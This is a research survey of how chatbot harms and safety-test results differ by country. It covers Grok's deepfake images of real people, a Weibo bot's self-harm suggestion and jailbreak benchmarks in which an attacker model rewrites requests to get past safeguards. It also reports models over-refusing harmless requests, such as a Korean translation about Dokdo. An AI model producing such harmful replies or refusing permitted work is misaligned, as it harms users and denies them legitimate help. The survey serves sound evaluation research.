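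X and xAI applied most of their restrictions to everyone, and only one depended on the user's country.

| Restriction in 2026 | Imposed by | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Image replies from Grok's X account for paying users only, from 9 January | X | All countries |
| No editing of real people into revealing clothes through that account, from 14 January | X | All countries |
| No new images of real people in bikinis or similar clothes | X | Only where such images are illegal |
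| Image generation on Grok's own website and app for subscribers only, by 19 March | xAI | All countries |
| Block on Grok | National governments | Indonesia until 1 February, Malaysia until 23 January, the Philippines until 21 January |

Despite the restrictions, people could still get edited pictures of real people in revealing clothes later in January through other parts of X and Grok's own website and app. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that the platform still carried explicit images.

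The three Asian governments restored access after X or xAI promised or introduced safeguards. India went further than it had over the Hindi slang, ordering X to remove unlawful images, punish the users responsible, review Grok's technology and governance, and report back. Japan asked X to make improvements under a law that carries no penalties. French prosecutors widened an existing investigation and searched X's Paris offices in February. Musk did not appear when they summoned him in April. In the United States, three senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores, and California's attorney general opened an investigation. Canada's privacy commissioner concluded in June that Grok had broken the country's privacy law.

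Even within one country, the law can treat two uses of the same model differently. Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, began investigating X on 12 January. But Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom could not investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images, because the Online Safety Act did not cover images made that way. Ofcom's powers therefore covered a picture posted in reply to a tweet but not the same picture made privately in the app.

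The two main European investigations have lasted most of a year. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the British case as open in October. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a formal investigation on 26 January, more than six months after Poland's letter, and that investigation was still pending in early December. An EU ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect that week.

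Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule as much as it needed to enforce the Digital Services Act, which already requires X to assess the risks of its services. X did not mention Grok as a risk in any of its three annual reports, and in one it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. By the last quarter of that year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. Such a gap in the developer's safety work would affect every country at once, whatever the local users were like.

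### Comment Robert and the "Robert Victims Alliance"

Comment Robert comments on Weibo users' posts without being asked. Weibo trained it on text from the platform, and it became popular in early 2024 for its unpredictable remarks. By June 2025 it had more than 1.7 million followers. Users who had received strange replies founded the "Robert Victims Alliance", where more than 390,000 members share screenshots.

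Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Is AI mingling or bullying me?*, collected about 4,100 submissions to the Alliance from 31 January to 31 December 2024 and kept 3,946 after cleaning. They divided each into the user's original post, Robert's reply and any comment the user had added on the exchange. Three researchers read 820 submissions and agreed on six themes, and a language model trained on these examples then sorted the whole collection. The model was 93% accurate on the hand-labelled set but may have been less accurate on submissions it had not been trained on.

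Three themes made up most of the collection: personal relationships, daily life and identity, and study or work. The others were social events, fan communities and entertainment, and sexuality and other sensitive topics. Personal posts became less common during the year, while submissions from fans held steady or increased. Posts on social and sexual subjects got the most likes, reposts and comments. Few of these posts sound like attempts to provoke a chatbot. One user, for example, had hoped to win concert tickets in a lottery.

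Chen and colleagues used a commercial tool to rate the tone of each part of the exchanges. Many people who had written something sad or frustrated sounded more positive after Robert's reply, and some gave Robert affectionate nicknames. Others began cheerfully and ended angry. Because users chose which exchanges to submit, the sample cannot show how often Robert cheered people up.

The researchers also ran Robert's replies through Perspective, Google's tool for detecting toxic language, which gave low average scores for toxicity and insults. They then read exchanges in which users reacted with discomfort or distress, and found harm that the tool had missed. When one user complained that someone had taken away their razor blades, an early version of Robert jokingly suggested another way to self-harm. In other cases it kept answering harmless posts with exaggerated praise that users took as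 mockery. Such replies contain few rude words, so a developer relying on a toxicity score would have judged them safe.

### Public replies on two platforms

Grok and Comment Robert both write short public replies on a social network, and both learned partly from posts on their own platform. Their worst replies mirrored what users had written. xAI's faulty instructions made Grok adopt the tone of the thread, and Robert sometimes echoed a user's despair as a joke. Almost everything else differs, including the model, the language, the law and probably the instructions, which Chen and colleagues do not describe.

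The two chatbots also differ in who starts the exchange. X users decide when Grok answers, so people who want to provoke it can send it as many hostile messages as they like. Robert answers posts that Weibo selects, which gives the company much of the control over who it talks to. Robert's harmful replies to people who had not addressed it show that a public chatbot can cause harm even when users aren't hostile, but they do not make it more dangerous than Grok.

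The absence of a political scandal like Turkey's doesn't show that Robert is safer. The study mentions replies about public controversies, such as whether high-speed trains should sell sanitary pads, but no insults to national leaders. Weibo may filter political subjects, as Microsoft did with XiaoIce, or the Alliance's members may not have posted replies of that kind.

Researchers could make a better comparison because the replies are public. If Robert picks posts at random, as Chen and colleagues write, a sample directly from its account would show how it treats ordinary users, without the Alliance's preference for odd or upsetting exchanges. Researchers could also sample Grok's replies in Hindi, Turkish, Polish and English in the same week, but they would have to save them quickly, since X and xAI have deleted offensive replies after past scandals.

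## How user populations differ between countries

Many explanations of these cases depend on the assumption that people in China, Japan, South Korea and the United States have different conversations with chatbots. Conversation logs can test this because they record what people typed. Surveys and experiments on attitudes are less direct, since they record what people think of chatbots or expect to feel when talking to one.

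### Complete ChatGPT histories from four countries

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) uses the complete chat histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, a total of 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. The researchers recruited participants through Clickworker, a website for small paid online jobs, and paid them to upload their histories. Complete histories avoid the main problem of the Lee Luda Gallery, where fans chose which conversations to post. But the participants are not representative of their countries, since they all did paid work online and many were students.

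Language models labelled each conversation by topic, purpose (work, coursework or personal) and intent. The main intents were *asking* for information or advice, *doing* (having ChatGPT carry out a task) and *expressing* emotions, statements or reflections. The study treats English as the dominant language in India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and Portuguese in Brazil.

| | India | Nigeria | Brazil | Pakistan |
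|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 557 | 243 | 246 | 206 |
| Men | 77% | 53% | 45% | 76% |
| Median age | 25 | 30 | 32 | 24 |
| Personal conversations | 61.5% | 55.0% | 63.7% | 55.4% |
| "Doing" conversations in the dominant language | 88.6% | 96.2% | 85.2% | 86.7% |
| "Expressing" conversations in the dominant language | 68.7% | 85.4% | 76.3% | 73.9% |

Most conversations were personal in every country, and the personal share differed by less than nine percentage points between countries. Topics varied more. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest group of conversations in Pakistan (7.2%), and current affairs was the second largest in Nigeria (7.0%). Health accounted for 17.3% of Brazilian conversations and 10.1% of Indian ones. Self-reflection was among the five largest groups only in Brazil.

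Money and online earning made up 17.7% of conversations in India but only 3.3% in Nigeria. Participants in both countries came from the same site for paid online work, which probably raised both figures but does not explain the gap.

The proportion of men can also change a country's total. Among Indian participants, coursework made up 26% of women's conversations and 18% of men's. If m is the proportion of men, the expected share of coursework in India is

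share = m × 18% + (1 − m) × 26%

The Indian sample was 77% men, which gives a coursework share of about 20%. If it had been 45% men, like the Brazilian sample, the share would be about 22%, even if no Indian user had changed their habits. In Brazil, men did more coursework than women (23% against 12%), and the same calculation gives about 17%. Giving the Indian sample Brazil's proportion of men would therefore widen the gap between the countries from about 3 points to more than 5. The calculation is rough because some people wrote far more than others, and the difference between Brazilian men and women may be due to chance.

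### Personal disclosure and language

By the end of the period, the classifier labelled about a fifth of conversations in each country as expressing. The true share is probably lower. In a sample that one of the researchers labelled by hand, the classifier found 78% of the expressive conversations, but only 35% of those it called expressive really were. If these rates held throughout, a measured share of 20% would correspond to a true share of

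20% × 0.35 ÷ 0.78 ≈ 9%

The classifier also agreed with the human labels better for Brazil than for Nigeria, so small differences between countries in this category mean little.

The growth in expressive conversations is more convincing because it appeared within individual users' histories. Among 449 people with long enough records, the measured share of these conversations rose by an average of 13.7 points between their first three active months and their last three. Users may have learned that ChatGPT gives better answers when it knows their situation, or newer versions may have encouraged them to say more. The data cannot separate these explanations, but if the second is right, the chatbot itself produces part of the user mix.

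One of the researchers also read 100 expressive conversations from each country. Few contained only feelings, and most people disclosed something personal to ask for help with it. An Indian user described a long-distance relationship at length, then asked whether the age gap was acceptable in India. A Nigerian user had paid a large sum to an online seller who stopped replying, and asked what to do. Such conversations are both intimate and practical, so two studies that put each conversation in a single category could easily classify them differently.

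Expressive conversations were more likely than others to be in a language other than the country's dominant one, although most were still in the dominant language. The difference came mostly from the topics people discussed. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared expressive conversations with others on the same topic, the median gap was 0.8 points. The gap was larger in some cases. In Nigeria, English accounted for 51% of expressive conversations in the "casual greetings" group and 90% of the others. For emotional struggles and self-worth in India, the figures were 71% and 81%. All these percentages are approximate because the language detector often misidentifies Hindi and Urdu written in Latin letters.

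### What companies report by country

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, have far more data than outside researchers but publish only summaries. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite OpenAI's finding that 27% of ChatGPT use worldwide in 2025 was for work and that its use was growing fastest in lower- and middle-income countries. OpenAI reported in 2026 that coding questions were about three times as common in India as in the median country. Anthropic has reported that use of Claude was heavily concentrated in high-income countries.

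These figures cover many more people than the Clickworker sample, but they do not show why countries differ. OpenAI inferred Indian users' gender from their names, and outsiders cannot re-analyse the conversations. OpenAI's list of topics includes recipes and role play but has no category for abuse, so a country's hostile users would be spread across other categories.

### Public logs by country

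For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to OpenAI's models, without an account, to people who agreed to have their conversations published. The first release contains about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, with each user's country inferred from their IP address. Users in the United States supplied 21.6% of the data, those in Russia 15.6% and those in China 10.0%. About 53% of the exchanges were in English, 13% in Chinese and 12% in Russian.

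In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) used a later release to compare five countries. They classified 61% of Australian conversations as work-related, compared with 84% in China, 53% in Canada, 51% in the United States and 41% in Britain. Their definition of work includes academic tasks, so the figures are not comparable with OpenAI's 27% or with Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's work category.

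The twofold difference in work use between WildChat's Chinese and British users may reflect who used the site, so it is not reliable evidence of how people in the two countries use chatbots. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, and WildChat's free version was on Hugging Face, a site used mainly by AI developers. Chinese visitors who found it there were probably more technical than average. British visitors could have used ChatGPT directly, so those who chose an anonymous research site may have wanted, for example, to avoid a subscription or keep a conversation off their own account. Ma and colleagues warn that these are not controlled comparisons between countries.

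The Australian data also changed too quickly for national culture to be the reason. Self-expression rose from 14% of conversations in December 2024 to 60% in June 2025, a larger change than the gap between China and Britain in work use. Persian accounted for 11% of the Australian conversations and Yoruba, a West African language, for 3%. These shares seem far too high for Australia as a whole. A few very active users could have produced them, or some people's internet connections may only have appeared to be Australian.

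A user's language does not reliably indicate their country. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) classified WildChat conversations by language and found that "dialogue" made up about 7% of English conversations, a notably higher share than in other languages. But English speakers in WildChat come from many countries, and people often switch to English for particular tasks.

### Hostile use

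No published study appears to compare how often people in different countries are hostile to the same chatbot. Researchers could try to make this comparison with WildChat, a dataset that records both the country and the toxicity of messages. Zhao and colleagues found that at least one of two detectors flagged 10.5% of users' messages in the dataset as toxic, and tracked the rate by month.

Toxicity is an imperfect measure of hostility, however. Of the messages flagged by OpenAI's detector, 88.5% were sexual, so a country could have a high rate because its users wrote erotica, even if they never insulted the chatbot. A few people can also have a large effect. In total, 211 users sent one ready-made prompt for getting around the model's restrictions 3,903 times.

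*The Potential of Chatbots for Emotional Support and Promoting Mental Well-Being* (Chin, Song and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a cross-country measurement. It covers SimSimi, a South Korean social chatbot that replies with sentences users have taught it. The study compared messages about sadness from 2016 to 2020 by 21,156 users in Malaysia and the Philippines with those by the same number of users in Canada, Britain and the United States. Swear words made up an average of 0.19% of the words in the Asian group's messages and 0.41% in the Western group's.

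The Western rate was about twice as high, but the difference was very small, at about 0.08 standard deviations. Someone who swears about a bad day is not necessarily abusing the chatbot. Chin and colleagues selected messages using English keywords such as "sad" and "depress", so they could have missed much of what people wrote in Malay or Tagalog. SimSimi does not record users' age or gender, so the researchers could not check whether one group had more teenage boys.

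In *Detecting Offensive Language in an Open Chatbot Platform*, Song, Hong and colleagues (2024) looked at offensive language more directly, in 6.25 million exchanges with SimSimi. Sexual talk accounted for 47.9% of the stretches of conversation they could assign to a topic. They analysed only English, although SimSimi works in 81 languages. BlenderBot 3's American logs and the Lee Luda Gallery can't provide the missing comparison between languages, because the chatbots and the definitions of hostility were different.

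There is better evidence that hostility varies between products. *Temporal Dynamics of Harmful Speech in Chatbot–User Dialogues* (2025) compared English messages sent to SimSimi with those in WildChat, mostly from the same countries. An automatic tool rated 4.02% of users' messages as toxic in SimSimi and 0.83% in WildChat. The study's headline rates, 7.72% and 1.39%, are less reliable because they add overlapping categories, counting some messages more than once. SimSimi's anonymity and playful tone may explain the difference, as may WildChat's notice that researchers would publish the conversations. The data also come from different years.

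*ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of conversations with five chatbots, shows a smaller contrast. One detector flagged toxic user messages in 10–11% of conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, but in 3.7% of those with Perplexity, an AI search service. People looking up facts probably have less reason to write something toxic.

Users can differ just as much within one website. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) examined 777,453 English conversations recorded between April and August 2023 on Chatbot Arena and a related demonstration site. The share containing harassing or hateful user messages ranged from 0.54% to 7.21%, depending on the model.

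To find out whether the models had provoked these messages, Zeng and colleagues separated each user's opening message from later ones. The rate in opening messages varied 36-fold between models, or 15-fold after the researchers removed duplicates. In later messages, the rate varied only about sevenfold. So most of the difference existed before the model had written anything. Hostile users may have preferred certain models, or people may have written provocative openings to test them. Many of the flagged messages asked for offensive content rather than attacking the chatbot. Even so, two groups of English-speaking users on the same site, in the same months, could behave very differently because of the model they were using.

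### Attitudes in East Asia and North America

In the first of two experiments, Folk, Wu and Heine asked 675 students at a Canadian university to rate how much they would enjoy a warm conversation with a friend, a stranger or a chatbot. Of these students, 419 were of East Asian descent and 256 were of European descent. Both groups preferred people, but the preference was weaker among students of East Asian descent. They rated a stranger above a chatbot by 0.23 standard deviations, compared with 0.99 for students of European descent.

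East Asian students born outside Canada expected to enjoy the chatbot 0.25 standard deviations more than those born in Canada. This suggests that where people grow up affects this expectation, although the two groups could have differed in other ways.

The second experiment compared 360 adults in the United States with 314 in China and 310 in Japan. Chinese participants expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more than to a stranger, while Americans preferred the stranger. Japanese participants viewed the chatbot, relative to a friend or a stranger, more favourably than Americans did but less favourably than Chinese participants did.

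The results were weaker when participants read and judged a conversation in which someone else bonded with either a chatbot or another human. Americans approved of the human friendship more than the chatbot friendship, by 0.60 standard deviations, while Chinese participants showed no significant preference. The Japanese preference did not differ significantly from the American one. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, neither Asian group differed significantly from the Americans in how much more unnerving they found the chatbot friendship than the human one.

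Folk, Wu and Heine attribute much of the difference in expected enjoyment to anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities in nonhuman things. They link it to Buddhist and Shinto traditions, which separate people less sharply from the rest of nature. Chinese and Japanese participants scored higher on anthropomorphism towards technology, and this statistically accounted for part of their greater expected enjoyment. But the researchers measured both at the same time, so the results don't establish which caused the other. Enjoying chatbots may lead people to see them as more human.

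The researchers excluded recruits who failed a question checking whether they knew who was talking in the conversation. About a third of the Chinese recruits failed, compared with a tenth of the Americans. The significant differences remained when the researchers included these people, so excluding them probably did not cause the differences.

### From attitudes to conduct

Folk, Wu and Heine suggest that such attitudes may help explain why XiaoIce has so many users. This is plausible, but their participants never talked to a chatbot, and the experiments did not measure politeness. People who expect to enjoy a conversation with a chatbot may still tease it or talk to it sexually. Anthropomorphism could also make some people kinder to a chatbot and others more eager to upset it.

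Other research does not fit a simple contrast between East and West. In *Coimagining the Future of Voice Assistants with Cultural Sensitivity* (2024), Japanese and American participants invented conversations with a voice assistant, and the Americans tended to write more about personal matters and building a relationship with the assistant. Chin and colleagues found that SimSimi users in Malaysia and the Philippines used slightly more words for negative emotions than Western users, while an earlier Twitter study of other countries had found the opposite pattern. People may express themselves differently to a private chatbot than to an audience. About 50% of SimSimi messages about low mood expressed emotional vulnerability, compared with 7.5% of the posts in another Twitter study.

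"Culture" can also be too broad a term to be a useful explanation. *Cultural differences in people's reactions and applications of robots*, a review, describes it as an "untidy and expansive set of material and symbolic concepts" that includes institutions and policies. By that definition, Chinese censorship and Weibo's account rules are part of Chinese culture. Attributing the politeness of XiaoIce's users to culture would then not show whether they were polite out of habit or because they feared losing their accounts.

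The same review notes that age, gender, expertise and occupation affect how people respond to machines. In Chin and Yi (2025), 33 people used a chatbot on the messaging app Telegram for ten days, and gender, a computing degree and anthropomorphism affected their moral emotions and their opinions of the chatbot's abilities. The sample was tiny, but it illustrates how much users can differ within one country.

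Differences between age groups within a country can be larger than differences between countries. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's Pakistani sample, the share of conversations about programming and technology was 10 to 29 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval) among people aged 18 to 25 than among those over 35. Even the low end of that range exceeds the nine-point spread in personal use across all four countries. Two chatbots launched in the same country could therefore attract very different conversations if one appealed to students and the other to their parents.

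Time since launch also matters. In early 2023, Brazilian participants used ChatGPT almost equally for work and for other purposes. The non-work share later rose to about 80%, close to the level in the other three countries. Comparing Brazil in 2023 with India in 2025 would therefore have made a difference in timing look like a difference between countries. Comparing Tay's first day with XiaoIce's second year has the same problem, because a new chatbot attracts people who are curious to test it, and many of them may leave within weeks.

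WildChat could provide a fairer test of hostility. Researchers could compare American and British visitors who used the same model in the same month, and count each person once so that a few heavy users did not dominate. They would also need human readers from both countries to separate insults from jokes and erotica. The dataset does not record age or gender, so any remaining difference could come from which people in each country visited the site.

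## What safety tests find when they are run country by country

Conversation logs record what people in each country type, but those people chose different products at different times. A safety evaluation avoids this problem by giving one model a fixed set of prompts for each country. The weights stay the same, so any difference in the replies is elicited behaviour. In the formula for R, these tests estimate the harm rates for particular kinds of conversation but not the shares. A model that fails often on one country's prompts may therefore still do little harm there if few users ask such things. The tests also do not show what a chatbot would learn from a year of local ratings.

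Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 of the world's 7,000-plus languages, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers.

### Translating, adapting and writing locally

The easiest way to test a model for another country is to translate an English test. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on 75 English prompts and their machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe replies to the English prompts, but it gave unsafe replies to 35 of the 375 translated ones (9.3%). The requests were the same in all six languages, so their subjects cannot explain the gap, although poor translation might. With so few English prompts, the true English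 rate could be as high as 4%.

A translated prompt can stop testing what its writer intended. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by several governments, for which Canada's AI safety institute prepared the Cantonese version. One prompt about copyright violation involved T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian reviewers judged replies by Canadian law, under which the poem's copyright had expired in 2016, so complying with the prompt would not have violated copyright.

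*KSAFE-MM* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026) adapted an English benchmark of harmful requests with pictures to South Korea by replacing foreign names, places and institutions with local ones. The share of harmful replies rose from 29.4% with the English originals to 38.2% with the adapted Korean prompts, but that comparison changes both the language and the content. On a single model, the rate rose only from 37.4% with plainly translated Korean prompts to 40.1% with adapted ones, so the language itself may account for much of the first increase. Only 8–10% of the items contained anything cultural, so there was also little to adapt.

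Locally written tests start from the country's own risks. In South Korea, for example, tenants can pay a landlord a large lump-sum deposit, known as *jeonse*, and some fraudsters specialise in stealing these deposits. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody would discover this crime by translating general English prompts about fraud. However, local tests make scores harder to compare. If a model does worse on Korean prompts than on French ones, it may be weaker in Korean, or the Korean prompts may be more difficult.

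Local people can also do the testing. Singapore's AI safety institute reports that in late 2024, more than 350 people in nine countries tested four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages.

### XL-SafetyBench in ten countries

XL-SafetyBench, released in May 2026, contains 5,500 locally written prompts for the United States, France, Germany, Spain, South Korea, Japan, India, Indonesia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. It uses one language per country, such as Hindi for India.

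The first part tests whether a model resists harmful requests. It covers 50 topics per country, half shared by all ten countries and half specific to one. A language model with web search proposed the local topics, a second model checked them, and two native speakers ranked them. Models then wrote requests on each topic in the local language, and the native speakers selected three per topic. Finally, an "attacker" model rewrote each request as a jailbreak, a disguised version that gets past a model's safeguards. It did this for three older models, and one successful version was kept for each. This produced 450 jailbreaks per country (50 topics × 3 requests × 3 models).

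The second part contains 100 everyday requests per country, each with a detail that would cause offence or legal trouble there. In a Turkish example, the user mentions a plan to throw away bread while asking for help with something else. People in Türkiye consider throwing away bread disrespectful, and the model should detect the problem without a hint.

Choi and colleagues use three measures. The *attack success rate* is the share of jailbreaks that drew harmful or partly helpful answers. The *neutral-safe rate* is the share that drew irrelevant or incoherent ones. What remains is proper refusal:

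proper refusals = 100% − attack success rate − neutral-safe rate

The *cultural sensitivity rate* comes from the everyday requests. It is the share of relevant replies in which the model noticed the local problem.

| Model | Attack success, ten-country average | United States | UAE | Cultural sensitivity, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 2.8% | 0.4% | 9.1% | 68.2% |
| Claude-4.6-Opus | 5.9% | 4.0% | 21.1% | 72.7% |
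| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.1% | 7.1% | 40.4% | 60.4% |
| Grok-4.20 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 43.4% | 30.4% | 78.4% | 76.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.1% | 40.4% | 63.8% | 64.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 50.0% | 29.1% | 80.0% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 59.2% | 37.3% | 84.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 92.0% | 94.0% | 68.7% | 11.5% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 98.8% | 99.3% | 97.8% | 13.8% |

These models date from early 2026 or before and their developers have since released newer ones, but the differences between countries are still informative. Grok failed on 3.1% of the American jailbreaks and 48.2% of the Spanish ones. Testing only in the United States would have ranked it slightly ahead of Claude-4.6-Opus, but in Spain it did about as badly as GPT-5.4. Seven of the ten models did worst on the prompts for the UAE, where Llama-4-Maverick did best.

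Differences in general language ability do not explain the pattern well. The models' scores on a multilingual knowledge test had almost no relation to attack success after Choi and colleagues removed the average differences between models and between languages. But because each country was tested in only one language, the results cannot separate the effect of Arabic, for example, from the effect of the Emirati subjects.

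Resistance to harmful requests and cultural awareness did not always go together. Gemini-3.1-Pro detected the most cultural problems, yet 43% of jailbreaks against it succeeded. Grok resisted more jailbreaks but missed three quarters of the cultural problems. Across all ten models, the more resistant ones tended to be more culturally aware (a correlation of −0.74 between attack success and cultural sensitivity), but this came largely from the three models with downloadable weights. Among the other seven, the correlation was −0.27, which could easily be chance. The two measures also diverged by country, with South Korea having the second-highest rates of both attack success and cultural sensitivity.

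The models recognised many cultural sensitivities when asked about them directly but missed them in longer requests. Choi and colleagues tested the same 200 sensitive points both ways, and the models recognised 83% of them in short, direct questions but only 50% when the detail was part of a longer request. Grok's rate fell from 84% to 25%. A quiz about customs would therefore overestimate how well a chatbot avoids offence in conversation.

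The way Choi and colleagues made the prompts may have favoured some developers. The attacker had to defeat three models from OpenAI and Google, so the surviving jailbreaks may work unusually well on newer models from those companies. Claude-4.6-Opus wrote the cultural scenarios and later took the test itself. The test also used only jailbreaks that had already succeeded somewhere, so an attack success rate of 47% does not mean that half of all hostile users would get harmful answers.

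Native speakers corrected some of the weaknesses of model-written prompts by discarding unnatural or irrelevant ones. Each country had two reviewers, and half of all the reviewers were co-authors of the study. They agreed on more than 92% of the yes-or-no checks but only moderately on how sensitive or country-specific a prompt was. All had a university degree, and two graduates cannot represent the range of opinion about manners and religion in a country like India.

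### Models that scored well without understanding

Choi and colleagues also tested 27 local models, three from each country except the United States. Some had low attack success rates, which would look like good safety if attack success were the only measure.

| Local model | Country | Attack success | Irrelevant or incoherent | Proper refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM | France | 8.0% | 62.9% | 29.1% |
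| Teuken-7B | Germany | 17.6% | 54.4% | 28.0% |
| Param2-17B | India | 24.2% | 72.7% | 3.1% |
| Sarvam-105B | India | 34.7% | 1.6% | 63.7% |
| EXAONE-236B | South Korea | 45.6% | 3.6% | 50.8% |

Param2-17B had a lower attack success rate than Sarvam-105B, a larger Indian model, but it properly refused only 3% of the requests and mostly failed to engage with the rest. A later version that understood Hindi better might well answer them, so the low rate is a poor guide to how safe an improved version would be. Four of the seven local models with attack success below 35% gave more irrelevant or incoherent answers than proper refusals. CroissantLLM's result is incomplete because about a fifth of the jailbreaks were too long for it to process.

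Local training did not produce much cultural awareness either. Most of the local models detected fewer than 15% of the problems in their own country's everyday requests, and the best, EXAONE-236B, detected 30%. Many were far smaller than the international models, but even the large ones detected less than the international models did.

### Testing cultural rules in English

A model that does badly in Hindi may lack the language, the cultural knowledge or both. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, separated the two in KIDBench, a test of how 13 models answer children aged 7 to 11. They wrote the children's questions in English and told each model that the child lived in China, India, Nigeria or Pakistan. A judge model scored the advice from 1 to 5 on how well it fitted local families and sources of help, using written rules for each country.

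Every model scored highest for Nigeria, and most scored lowest for Pakistan or India. The best model, Qwen-3.6-27B, scored above 4.2 for all four countries and 4.88 for Nigeria. Language skill cannot explain these gaps, since the questions and answers were in English.

In a separate test, Arif and colleagues translated questions into Mandarin, Hindi and Urdu and scored the replies for general child safety. Scores for Urdu were significantly worse than for the other languages, but scores for Hindi did not differ significantly from those for English. The translated test alone would therefore have raised little concern about India, where the cultural test found a weakness. Both tests found a weakness for Pakistan. The two tests are only loosely comparable because the translated questions did not indicate that a child was asking.

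The high Nigerian scores may reflect rules that are easy to satisfy. Arif and colleagues also asked three people from each country to compare pairs of replies from two models. Agreement was 62% for China but only 33% for Nigeria, where one reviewer called 64% of the pairs ties and another only 4%. Because the Nigerian reviewers disagreed this much about which advice suits a child, a score of 4.88 from a single judge model cannot establish that the advice is suitable for Nigerian children.

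### Korean risks in words and pictures

KSAFE-MM contains 14,135 pairs of pictures and text in Korean. Most are locally written and draw on subjects that Koreans argue about online. In one failure, a model falsely linked North Korea to the May 18 Democratic Uprising of 1980, a claim that deeply offends many South Koreans and that a general test of dangerous requests would miss.

Kim and colleagues tested 12 models and reported how often each refused alongside how often it produced something harmful.

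| Model | Harmful replies, local part | Refusals, local part |
|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA X THINK (South Korea) | 10.4% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 14.5% | 41.9% |
| VARCO-VISION-2.0 (South Korea) | 28.6% | 26.8% |
| Ministral-3 8B | 32.6% | 6.0% |
| A.X-4.0-VL-Light (South Korea) | 43.0% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 27B | 48.6% | 13.3% |

The three Korean models range from the safest of the twelve to one of the least safe, so a model's origin is a poor guide to its behaviour. The two models with the fewest harmful replies also refused unusually many harmless requests on a separate benchmark. When asked to translate what people in a picture said about Dokdo, islands that both South Korea and Japan claim, one model declined because the translation might cause an international conflict. Zo's blocklist similarly ended harmless conversations along with hostile ones.

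Gemma 27B gave harmful replies to 13% of plainly worded requests and to 74% of requests disguised with the most effective of ten methods. That gap is far larger than the one between translated and adapted prompts. A comparison of two countries would therefore be misleading if the testers had used more skilful disguises in one of them.

### Emotional support over several turns

XL-SafetyBench judges a single reply, but users of social chatbots often disclose a problem gradually. *EMPATH* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tests emotional-support chatbots over several turns, with one model playing 34 invented characters who seek help. A judge model then reads each whole conversation and scores it from 1 to 10 on 19 measures. To score well, a chatbot talking to a Mexican user has to recognise indirect local expressions of despair and suggest Mexican crisis lines instead of the American number. The test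 also has an American version, but Chacón Sartori reports results only in Mexican Spanish, so the results do not compare countries.

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 8.79, 8.63 and 8.05, but there were gaps of up to six points on single measures. Requiring the judge to answer five yes-or-no questions for each measure lowered the overall mean from 8.49 to 7.14 and moved Claude into first place.

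Repeating the test changed the results even more. Over five runs with the same character and instructions, Claude's score for suggesting crisis services ranged from 2 to 10. DeepSeek scored between 3 and 9 over ten runs of a conversation in which a user mentioned childhood abuse and then changed the subject. In three of those runs, it brought up the abuse again. A developer who ran such a conversation once in Mexico and once in the United States could easily mistake this variation for a difference between countries.

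KIDBench also includes simulated conversations in which a model plays a child for five turns. At the lowest point, the quality of some models' answers had fallen by almost a full point on the five-point scale, mainly because they began to give generic refusals and less emotional support. Revealing harmful information contributed less to the decline. A one-turn test would have missed it. But simulated users may sound more alike than real people, and neither test includes users like those who spent long conversations "taming" Lee Luda.

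### How automated judges differ between languages

XL-SafetyBench, KIDBench, KSAFE-MM and EMPATH all used language models to judge most replies. Choi and colleagues' judge agreed with human reviewers on 83% of jailbreak replies and 88% of cultural ones, but the team checked it in only seven of the ten countries, with one reviewer in each. Kim and colleagues' judges agreed with people on 81% of 300 replies. The judges' errors matter little when comparing countries if they are equally common everywhere, and national AI safety institutes have tested whether they are.

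The institutes belong to a ten-member network that includes Kenya, Japan, the United States and the European Union. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led its multilingual test, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The participants translated over 6,000 prompts and tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Native speakers then checked the judge model's decisions.

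Human reviewers judged the two models' replies acceptable 85.1% and 73.7% of the time on average. Results in other languages were usually slightly worse than in English, but stayed within about 10–15% of the English results. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest, with about half the replies acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one model. On privacy, results were worse in English than in the other languages.

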